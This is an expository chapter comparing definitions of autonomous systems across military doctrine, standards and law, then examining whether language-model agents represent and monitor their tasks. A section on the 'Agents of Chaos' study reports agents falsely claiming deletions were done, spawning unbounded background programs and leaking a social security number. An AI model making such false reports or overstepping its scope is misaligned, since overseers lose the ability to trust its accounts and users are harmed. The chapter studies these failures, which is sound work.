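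The crash doesn't settle whether the car was autonomous either. Sifakis could say it was, because it perceived, planned and chose its actions without a driver, even though it did some of this badly. For Antsaklis, the answer depends on which uncertainties are considered. The car could pull over safely after many kinds of collision, but not with a person underneath it. Cruise recalled the software in 950 units and changed the part that classifies collisions. The company said that with the new version, the car would have stayed in place after its first stop and would not have had to depend on the wheel diagnostic.

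## How military doctrine, standards and law define autonomous systems

California law classed the Cruise car as autonomous because the state's Vehicle Code applies the word to technology that can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Cruise therefore needed the permits that the state suspended. Armed forces, standards bodies and legislators elsewhere have written their own definitions using different criteria, so the same machine can count as autonomous under one definition but only as automated under another.

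### Understanding a commander's intent

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, 2017), a guide to drones for commanders and planners, sets one of the strictest criteria for autonomy. It describes an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose a course of action that will bring about a desired state. It doesn't depend on human oversight, and its individual actions may be unpredictable.

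The government had explained this idea more fully at United Nations talks in 2016, where it said that a fully autonomous weapon would understand what a commander intends to do "and perhaps more importantly why" (quoted in Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Such a weapon would have to represent both its orders and the purpose behind them. The relief helicopters described earlier would not meet this standard, since they would leave food at the given coordinates even after the survivors had moved away.

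Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, would also qualify as autonomous. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a House of Lords committee, Watts says that once a crew switches Phalanx to automatic mode, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. The ministry's doctrine nevertheless classed it as automated.

Critics thought this made the UK's promises about autonomous weapons nearly empty. The doctrine said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, but it also said that such weapons did not exist and might never exist. *Shifting definitions* (2018), a paper from the campaign group Article 36, argues that a promise like this could "appear progressive without actually applying any constraint". The armed forces could keep acquiring weapons that select their own targets, as long as none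 of them understood intent. Taddeo and Blanchard add that people may then classify such weapons under the familiar category of "automatic" and miss the ethical and legal problems they raise.

The ministry had several reasons for its definition:

- Manufacturers often call a product autonomous when the British military would consider it automated. The ministry wanted fixed meanings because it had tied both terms to its weapons policy and its reading of international law.
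- An automated weapon can carry out complicated tasks but can't make complex decisions, and a person always sets the limits within which it operates.
- Phalanx's automatic mode has very narrow limits and serves only to destroy incoming fire. If there is clearly no time for a person to respond, the ministry thinks it is easier to show that using the automatic mode is lawful.
- Commanders and politicians would be unlikely to want a fully autonomous weapon, because it could restrict their own decisions.

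The second and third reasons are good grounds for treating a ship's gun differently from a weapon that searches for targets across a city. But the relevant difference is how tightly people have limited where and when the weapon can operate and what types of target it can attack. A definition could refer to those limits directly, without mentioning understanding.

The UK Ministry of Defence began to soften its position in 2018. According to Article 36, the ministry accepted in an annex to a paper on human-machine teams that even simple mechanical devices might count as autonomous in a technical sense, though no machine has ethical or legal autonomy. It considered the word "autonomous" more useful for describing a relative ability to accomplish a task. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with *UK Air Power*. As Watts points out, the November 2022 edition still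 said that the UK had no armed autonomous aircraft and didn't intend to develop any. In a separate policy from the same year, the ministry moved the emphasis to people and opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement".

The House of Lords committee recommended in December 2023 that the government adopt an operational definition, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*. The government was still resisting the following April, as a peer complained in a debate published by Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). In September 2026, however, Britain welcomed a UN report that describes autonomous weapons by what they can do. This description sets a much lower threshold than the old British one, although welcoming a report does not amount to adopting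 its wording as national doctrine.

### Selecting and engaging targets

The US Department of Defense has used a much lower threshold since 2012. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, which Watts quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted a similar definition in 2016, covering any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes damaging or destroying it.

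Both definitions leave out how the machine does these things. A weapon that follows one simple rule is autonomous if that rule picks the target. Phalanx in automatic mode therefore qualifies, even if a sailor is watching and can stop it. The US definition explicitly includes weapons that people supervise and can override.

The US directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or a person chooses the target. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon developed in the 1980s, is autonomous because it flies over an area, searches for enemy radars and attacks one that it finds. A homing missile also steers itself, but it is semi-autonomous if an operator has already chosen the ship it will hit, even if its guidance system is more sophisticated than the Harpy's.

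This criterion has two weaknesses. The first is that "select" is vague. Taddeo and Blanchard cite the political scientist Heather Roff's objection that the US definition doesn't make clear whether selecting includes detecting. If a person has to detect the target first, the weapon does much less by itself.

The second is that outsiders often can't check what the operator did, since a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which the manufacturer disputes. Watts, who has catalogued such weapons from public sources, says outsiders generally can't determine whether a given system is autonomous because they can't verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

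### Twelve official definitions

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020. The differences are easiest to see when the definitions are applied to one weapon, such as a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a ship, with a sailor beside it who can switch it off at any moment.

| Whose definition | Is the gun an autonomous weapon? |
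|---|---|
| United States, ICRC | Yes, it selects and attacks targets by itself |
| Netherlands | No, because a person can still stop the attack |
| Norway | Probably not, because Norway excludes highly automatic weapons with tight limits in space and time |
| France | No, because the crew still has a link to it |
| China | No, because people can switch it off and it doesn't learn |
| United Kingdom | No, because it doesn't understand intent |

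One of the five conditions in China's 2018 definition is that the weapon kills regardless of circumstances and targets. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on weapons that meet China's definition would add little. A ban based on France's definition would also change little, because France said in 2016 that the weapons it was describing did not yet exist.

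None of the twelve definitions treats self-monitoring as enough to make a system autonomous. Canada's working definition comes nearest, because it refers to a system's understanding of "the world, itself, and the situation", but it also requires the system to choose between courses of action to reach goals. NATO's definition likewise combines goals with awareness of a changing situation. The US and ICRC definitions require neither self-monitoring nor an explicit model of the task.

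Taddeo and Blanchard make two criticisms of these definitions as a group. First, several governments treat autonomy as the absence of human control. A machine can operate independently while a person supervises it, so a definition should separate the technical matter of what the machine can do by itself from the moral and legal matter of how much control people should keep. Second, only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is no longer quite the system that lawyers and engineers reviewed, so its behaviour is harder to predict.

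Their own definition covers any artificial agent that can change its internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, and can identify, select or attack a target, both without direct intervention by another agent. The agent doesn't have to be able to learn. The definition excludes landmines because they only react to a trigger. But the requirement about internal states is easy to meet. Without the targeting requirement, even the self-checking infusion pump might qualify, because its timers advance and start new checks without intervention.

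### The United Nations text

States have negotiated over a shared definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Much of the argument was about one verb. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes a 2025 draft that described a system able to "select and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Delegates disagreed about whether to add "identify", and the version of December that year, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included it. (GGE on LAWS stands for the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

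A definition that requires a weapon to identify, select and engage targets by itself is narrower than one that requires it only to select and engage them. Suppose an analyst marks ten vehicles as enemy tanks, and a drone chooses which of them to attack and engages them. A state could argue that the narrower definition excludes this drone because the analyst identified the targets.

Just before the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the paragraph that characterises these weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows. A system's intended purpose and main function do not matter. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria but did not adopt them.

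He also explained an exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets", which the people planning the attack must have chosen themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. If a commander chooses three tanks at a crossroads, a weapon that attacks only those three falls under the exception. If the commander instead orders it to attack any tank in the valley, it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon because it selects which tanks to hit.

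A test of capability partly avoids the problem Watts raised, because inspectors wouldn't need to know whether an operator approved a particular strike. But finding out what the software can do may be just as hard. The test also covers a weapon that has an automatic mode meeting the description, even if a navy always runs it in manual mode.

This is the most widely accepted definition so far, but it has no legal force of its own. Turkey said before the adoption that it regarded the characterisation as descriptive and that the report created no new obligations. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, while Austria called for negotiations and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties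 to the Convention*. The conference met in November and agreed only to continue work for another two years, without starting to negotiate binding rules, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### Driving automation without the word "autonomous"

SAE International, an association that writes engineering standards for the car industry, advises against the word "autonomous" altogether. The April 2021 edition of its standard J3016 gives two main reasons. First, robotics researchers used the word for systems that make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but some cars depend on communication with outside systems, and SAE prefers to call those cooperative. Second, lawyers use the word for self-government, but even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and its users' commands.

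J3016 instead defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 5 the system can drive wherever a competent human driver could. To separate the levels in between, the standard has to specify who watches what, and it gives each kind of watching its own definition:

- Monitoring the driving environment means detecting and classifying objects and events on the road and preparing a response.
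- Monitoring vehicle performance means checking for failures in the vehicle, such as a loss of braking power.
- Monitoring the driving automation system's performance means judging whether the system is driving properly.

At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and supervise it. Suppose a Level 2 car approaches a lorry lying across a motorway, and its software classifies the lorry as a bridge. The camera, computer and brakes are working, so the car's self-checks detect no fault. Only someone who compares the car's behaviour with the road ahead can tell that it is about to crash.

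At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, while it is switched on. The person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the system signals them to, or when something in the vehicle has obviously failed. At Level 4, the usual level for a robotaxi, the system handles those situations itself and brings the car to a safe stop if necessary. It can do this only in the conditions it was designed for.

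The step from Level 2 to Level 3 depends on the system watching the road. Self-monitoring matters more at the step to Level 4, where the car can no longer rely on a human to take over. But a car that only monitored its own parts would not reach even Level 1, which requires the system to do some of the steering or speed control.

### Changing goals and inferring outputs

The international vocabulary standard for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), calls a system autonomous only if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. It treats everything below that level as a degree of automation, including full automation, in which a system performs its entire mission without outside help.

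By ISO's test, NASA's Remote Agent was automated, because engineers gave it both of its goals. Under British doctrine, the Ministry of Defence would call a machine autonomous if it perfectly understood its commander's intent and always served it, but ISO would call the same machine only automated. A badly designed program that drifted from one goal to another without supervision might be autonomous for ISO but only automated for the ministry.

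The European Union's AI Act (2024) includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system and doesn't define autonomous systems separately. Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on this definition explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A system lacks autonomy in this sense only if it needs full manual involvement. It can be autonomous even if a person types in every input, as long as the person doesn't specify or control the output exactly.

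Because the Act's threshold for autonomy is so low, it excludes ordinary software mainly by requiring inference. Its preamble says the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people to carry out operations automatically. The guidelines do include some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis, so software can be an AI system without having learned anything from data.

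### Four machines under six definitions

The table applies these definitions to four systems. The infusion pump is version B from the first section, with self-checks but no drug data. The gun is Phalanx in automatic mode, and the robotaxi drives at Level 4. The language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on text chooses and carries out steps towards a goal set by a user, such as correcting a company's customer records.

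| | Self-checking pump | Missile-defence gun | Robotaxi | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctrine (2017) | Automated | Automated | Between the two | Depends on what counts as understanding |
| US directive and ICRC | Not a weapon | Autonomous | Not a weapon | Not a weapon by itself |
| UN text (2026) | Not a weapon | Probably covered | Not a weapon | Not a weapon by itself |
| SAE J3016 | Not a road vehicle | Not a road vehicle | Level 4 automation | Not a road vehicle |
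| ISO/IEC 22989 | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated, unless it can change its own goal without oversight |
| EU AI Act | Not an AI system | Exempt if its use is exclusively military | AI system | AI system |

The British doctrine concerned unmanned aircraft, so the other entries in its row are analogies. The robotaxi fits neither of the doctrine's categories well. Parts of its software learned from examples instead of following rules that people wrote, so its output is hard to predict, but the software represents little about why the passenger is travelling. The language-model agent is also hard to classify, because it accepts broad instructions in ordinary language and chooses its own steps. This at least resembles the ability that the ministry expected in 2017 to be many years away.

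### Which disagreements change legal duties

The UK and the US gave Phalanx different labels, but the label doesn't change the law that applies to its use. Under international humanitarian law, a crew that uses the gun must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Lawyers at the UK Ministry of Defence must also review every new weapon before it enters service, including those the ministry considers automated.

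The label does affect policies that use it. Britain's promise not to develop autonomous weapons restricted almost nothing under one definition but would have been a serious commitment under the other. In the US, Directive 3000.09 generally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. It exempts some weapons that operators supervise, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks too large or too fast for people to handle. Phalanx can therefore be autonomous under the directive without needing this approval.

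A binding treaty's definition of autonomous weapons would determine which weapons its rules covered. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for two rules that go beyond existing law. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon with an outdated description of the bus could recognise it perfectly and still attack civilians. Neither rule would restrict any existing weapon under the 2017 British definition, but both could apply to weapons already in service under the UN group's reading.

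For cars, the dispute over the word "autonomous" is mostly about terminology. California's law uses the word and SAE avoids it, but a robotaxi is autonomous under California's law and Level 4 under SAE's standard. The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 has practical consequences, because it concerns whether the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road, and courts may consider that when they decide who is liable for a crash. A manufacturer that calls a Level 2 car autonomous may lead its driver to stop watching the road when they still have to.

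Under the AI Act, a small technical change can matter more than a large difference in independence. If the manufacturer of the self-checking pump replaces its fixed pressure limit with a model trained on thousands of infusions to recognise a blockage, the pump probably now contains an AI system. It still monitors only itself and needs a nurse as often as before. Medical device law applies to both versions, but the AI Act could apply only to the second.

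How much the Act requires depends mainly on what the system is for. If the Act classes a system as high-risk, human oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. But the Act provides no scale for measuring autonomy. Two engineers could agree that a system is high-risk and still disagree about how closely someone has to watch it, if one counts how often people intervene and the other counts how many decisions the system makes.

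## Which kind of system a language-model agent is

The language-model agent is the hardest of the four machines in the last table to classify, because its entries depend on what it understands and whether it can change its own goals. Some writers classify it by definition. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) calls agents autonomous because they make decisions and act to achieve a goal, and calls a system automated if its designers fix every possible decision in advance. This difference is real, since nobody writes a rule for each request a customer might type, but it doesn't show whether an agent represents what someone has asked it to do or can detect its own mistakes.

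### The model and the software around it

A language-model agent has two layers. One is a language model, a neural network that reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other is ordinary software that sends text to the model, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. This software counts tokens because they cost money and the model can take in only a limited number at once. It also retries failed calls, stops calls that take too long and writes a log. All of this is self-monitoring, and servers did most of it long before language models existed.

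Suppose a customer types "cancel my duplicate order" to a shop's agent. On Monday she pressed the button twice and bought the same lamp twice, as orders 1041 and 1042. On Tuesday she bought a third lamp of the same kind for her brother, as order 1057, to go to his address. If all goes well, the agent deals with her request like this:

1. The software passes her message to the model, along with the shop's instructions and a list of actions the model can request.
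2. The model requests her recent orders. The shop's server is busy and the call fails, so the software waits a second and tries again. The model receives only the list of orders.
3. The model compares the three orders and requests the cancellation of 1042.
4. The software checks the format of the request, sends it, and logs the shop's reply, "success".
5. The model writes to the customer that it has cancelled the duplicate.

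Suppose that in step 3 the model picks 1057 instead, because it is the latest order for the same lamp. The request has the right format, the shop returns "success", and nothing exceeds a limit on time or tokens, so the software logs a normal run, but the brother gets no lamp. To detect this mistake, the agent would need to represent that a duplicate here is an order with the same item and address as another order placed moments earlier.

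The model can miss errors that the software records. Suppose the model picks the right order, and the shop cancels that order and refunds £30, but the shop's reply gets lost. The software times out and resends the request, and the shop's badly designed system refunds another £30. The model receives a single "success", although the software logged two attempts.

Some errors get past both layers. Suppose "success" means only that the shop has accepted the request, and order 1042 is already on a van. The log shows a success, and the model tells the customer that the order is cancelled. The agent could discover the error only by looking up the order again.

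By itself, the software is instrumented automation, like version B of the infusion pump. If the model represents the task, the agent as a whole belongs in the same cell of the table as version D. However, the software and the model may not work together as well as the pump's two halves do, because the model receives only what the software passes on.

### Evidence that models represent tasks

Engineers know what each entry in the pump's drug library stands for because they wrote it, but a language model's internal states result from training, so researchers have to work out what those states stand for. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model calculates while processing text.

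In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, but a probe could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of about 1.7 per cent.

But the network may not use a fact that researchers can decode, just as the delivery robot's battery reading correlated with distance without representing it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations to switch the decoded colour of a disc. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the information.

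Eric Todd and colleagues did something similar for tasks in 2023. They gave language models pairs of words with opposite meanings and averaged the outputs of a few of the models' components. This average, which they called a function vector, stood for the operation of producing an opposite. When they added it to the activations of a model reading a new word without any examples, the model often produced the word's opposite.

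More recent work has studied much larger models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for words that a model is ready to say but isn't necessarily about to say. They worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A network processes text in a series of stages, and their method, the Jacobian lens, scores every token in the vocabulary at each stage. Apart from a rescaling step, the formula is

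scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

*h* is the list of activations at an intermediate stage. *J* is the average effect that a small change in *h* has on the network's final stage, at the same point in the text and at later ones. *W* is the network's own table for turning the final stage into a score for each token. The researchers averaged *J* over 1,000 prompts so that it reflects what the model tends to say in general, not what it is about to say in one particular text.

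When researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect, the words "halfway" and "done" scored highly during the task, though neither appeared in the request or the answer. In another test, they asked it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. At one point in that sentence, the top-scoring words at successive stages went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". So the model seems to have represented its task, its progress and the correct result.

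To check that the model uses these states, Gurnee and colleagues changed them. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer". They swapped the activations for "soccer" with those for "rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

They then split a fuller internal representation of each concept into two parts. The part the lens could express in words made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping that part worked 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest at the same strength. When the researchers suppressed the states the lens detects, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

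This is good evidence that some of the states affect what a model reports and how it reasons, but much weaker evidence that a particular state is missing. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When researchers asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The label appeared only when they asked for the part of speech, though the model had evidently used the information both times. An auditor who used the lens to look for a rule and found nothing therefore couldn't conclude that the model wasn't following it.

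The lens also mostly finds concepts that a single token can express. Anthropic was studying its own models, but the work did get some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic during the research, which changed partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

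A more serious gap for an agent is that these tasks took place almost entirely within the text, where a model that has counted to five can hardly be wrong about being done. In the lamp example, the same "done" representation could become active while the parcel was still on the van.

### Whether a model can monitor itself

The software's checks cover the calls a model makes, but not what happens inside the model. A model might be able to monitor that itself. Asking it isn't enough to find out, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can produce such descriptions whatever is going on inside. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by putting a known state into the model and then asking about it. (Anthropic had first announced the results in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language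 models*.)

The main experiment went as follows:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. The remainder represented dust.
2. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added the dust vector to its activations, and on others he added nothing.
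3. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word, identified the right concept and gave a coherent answer.

He did this for 50 words and nine Claude models. The best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and only when he injected at the right stage and strength. Some failures were odd, such as this answer after an injection of "ocean": "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

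In 100 trials without an injection, the models Anthropic had released never reported one. To test whether injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no. It said yes no more often than it did without the injection.

An engineer would still consider this a poor fault monitor. It misses four faults in five, and 100 trials without a false alarm don't rule them out, because a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce the same result more than a third of the time. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps and something disturbs its activations in 100 of them. At that false-alarm rate, the monitor would detect about 20 of the disturbances and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

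Later studies have repeated the main result and narrowed down what it means. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. The ability was strongest when the model answered as the assistant its later training had produced, so they conclude that this training brings out most of the ability. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models. Like a limit check, these models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify what it was. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

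Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to what an agent could use. He wrote an unrelated word, "bread", into the text as Opus 4.1's own answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that it was an accident. If he also injected the vector for "bread" earlier in the text, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was apparently comparing its answer with its earlier activations. An agent could use such a comparison to notice an action it hadn't planned, although an injected vector can fool it.

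Gurnee and colleagues found signs of a similar check. When they told the model not to think of something and it failed, the lens sometimes showed "damn". When they wrote the start of an answer that went against the model's preferences, the lens showed "but".

All but the last two of these experiments depend on a disturbance that would never occur in ordinary use. Macar and colleagues told the model to expect an injection on half the trials. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

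Even perfect introspection of this kind might not stop the model from cancelling the brother's lamp. If the model takes "duplicate" to mean the latest order for the same item, then cancelling 1057 matches its representation of the task, and its activations may look quite normal. The infusion pump had the same problem when its motor ran at exactly the rate the nurse had entered, which was wrong.

### When the agent's report is wrong

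In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels, and let twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and stored notes. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

In one case, a researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, because the reset had removed only Ash's own access to the account.

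In another conversation, Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who wrote. OpenClaw gave it no way to ignore messages. When a researcher demanded that Ash delete her colleagues' names from its memory, it removed them from its files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the current conversation.

In a third case, Ash responded to a small request to monitor a file for changes by starting two background programs with no stopping condition, and wrote "Setup Complete!" In a related test, a researcher asked Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

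These failures need different remedies. A limit on running time would have stopped the background programs, and a token budget could have ended the conversation, without any representation of what the tasks were for. Ordinary software has had such limits for decades. But they would not have caught the false report about the email, because the reset itself worked. Ash needed to look in the mailbox to detect the error, just as the relief helicopters checked that a box was still attached.

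Shapira and colleagues attribute much of this to the lack of a self-model. They use a six-level scale of autonomy by their co-author Reuth Mirsky. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task alone. At level 3 it can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. The researchers judge that the OpenClaw agents had the understanding of level 2 but took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and rewriting their own instructions.

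In another respect, the agents used less freedom than they had. Every 30 minutes, an OpenClaw function called a heartbeat prompts the model to go through a checklist, to which the agent can add its own next steps. (NASA's heartbeats only show that a component is running.) The agents rarely used the heartbeat to pursue a goal and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously.

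The study can't show how common these failures are, because the researchers looked for single examples and did not estimate rates. OpenClaw was also at an early stage, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run. The false reports described here all came from Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, so they are poor evidence about agents built on other models.

### A missing limit or an ineffective one

Another agent in the study, Jarvis, managed an inbox in which one email contained its owner's social security number. When a researcher who wasn't its owner asked for the number, Jarvis refused. When he asked for the full email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. The refusal suggests that Jarvis represented some limit on disclosing the number, but that limit seems to have applied to the request that named the number and didn't stop Jarvis from sending an email that contained it.

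Suppose a developer tests a more capable model and finds that it usually stays within its authorised scope but sometimes oversteps it. The model may have no internal state that represents the limit when it oversteps, or it may have one that doesn't control its behaviour. The test results are compatible with both explanations.

Researchers could try to tell the two apart by the method used for Othello and for the sports, looking for a state that represents the limit, changing it, and seeing what follows. If the change altered both what the model said about its permissions and what it did, the limit would be guiding action. If it altered only what the model said, the model would be representing the limit for use in conversation but not in choosing its actions. If they found no such state, they would learn less, because their tools can miss one.

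The answer would affect how developers fix the problem. If the model doesn't represent the limit, clearer instructions may be enough. If it already does, repeating the instruction may achieve little, and developers have to change the model or make the software block the action. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that changing the model can work. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the states corresponding to those principles.

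### Measuring autonomy from the record

A company that rents a model from its developer usually can't inspect the activations at all, but it can keep a record of what its agents do. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose to measure autonomy from that record alone. Their method looks at each task and asks who created it and whether the agent had to consult anyone about it. The score is

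autonomy = *w*₁ × (tasks the agent created / all tasks) + *w*₂ × (1 − tasks needing consultation / all tasks)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1, and a company can choose them to suit its work. A hospital, for instance, might give consultation more weight than initiative.

In the lamp example, the customer sets one task, and the agent divides it into four of its own: find the orders, compare them, cancel one and tell the customer. It has therefore created 4 of the 5 tasks. Suppose it asks her which lamp she means before it cancels anything. One task in five then needs consultation, and with equal weights the score is

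0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8

If the agent doesn't ask, and cancels her brother's lamp, the score rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9.

Trumpler and colleagues say that the score doesn't measure intelligence, reasoning or performance, so this isn't a flaw by the standards of the proposal. The score improves on the ratio of steps without user input because it also records where the tasks came from. Software can calculate it continuously, so a company could notice if an agent gradually stopped consulting people.

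Trumpler and colleagues tested it on the beer game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another. A language model ran each company. Across 240 ten-week runs, the researchers varied one company's instructions at a time, from letting the user make every decision to letting the user only watch. Higher scores were associated with lower costs at the distributor and higher costs at the retailer. The differences at the factory and the wholesaler were not statistically significant.

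The simulated user approved every request, so consulting could never correct a mistake, though it might have with the lamps. The agents also had instructions to maintain a service level of at least 95 per cent, but the retailer filled 29 per cent of its orders on average and even the factory filled only 82 per cent. The retailer may have been unable to meet the target, because it started with 16 units, faced demand for 32 in the first four weeks, and had to wait at least four weeks for anything it ordered. The autonomy score averaged 0.83 across all the runs, and it does not depend on whether the agents met the target or why they missed it.

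The score also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. An agent that turns one request into a single task of its own has created half of the tasks, while one that turns it into 19 has created 95 per cent, even if both do the same things. Pointless tasks raise the score as much as useful ones. Without being asked, Ash and Flux began designing a protocol for coordinating with each other during their nine-day conversation, and those tasks would have raised their scores.

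In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) define an agent's autonomy by how well it performs on tasks of increasing complexity, using records from existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Under this definition, cancelling the wrong order without help would not raise an agent's autonomy. The definition is close to Antsaklis's view that autonomy means achieving goals under uncertainty, and neither requires looking inside the machine.

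Such a measure covers only the kinds of work that its tests cover. Wang and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of employment in the United States. They classed 88 per cent of management work as digital, yet only 1.4 per cent of the test examples concerned management. Programming tasks are popular partly because their results are easy to check. A request like the customer's is harder to test because the right result depends on whom she bought the third lamp for.

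## Who is responsible when each kind of system causes harm

When the shop's agent cancels the order for the brother's lamp, the shop can send another one, but deciding who deserves the blame is harder. The customer made an honest request, nobody at the shop was watching, and the engineers who trained the model may never have heard of the shop. If a nurse enters 50 mL an hour instead of 5 on a self-checking pump, it is at least clear who pressed the buttons. The difference comes partly from how much of the task each machine interprets for itself.

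### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame: the person had enough control over what happened, and knew or could have found out what was likely to follow. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel does not meet the first condition, and a nurse who gives the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle does not meet the second. But people who did not know they would do harm can still deserve blame if they took too little care to find out, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*.

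The operating manual of an ordinary machine helps determine whether the operator or the manufacturer is responsible for harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that a manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it specifies what the machine will do in normal use. An operator who knows this can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same principle applies to products without manuals, such as candles. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

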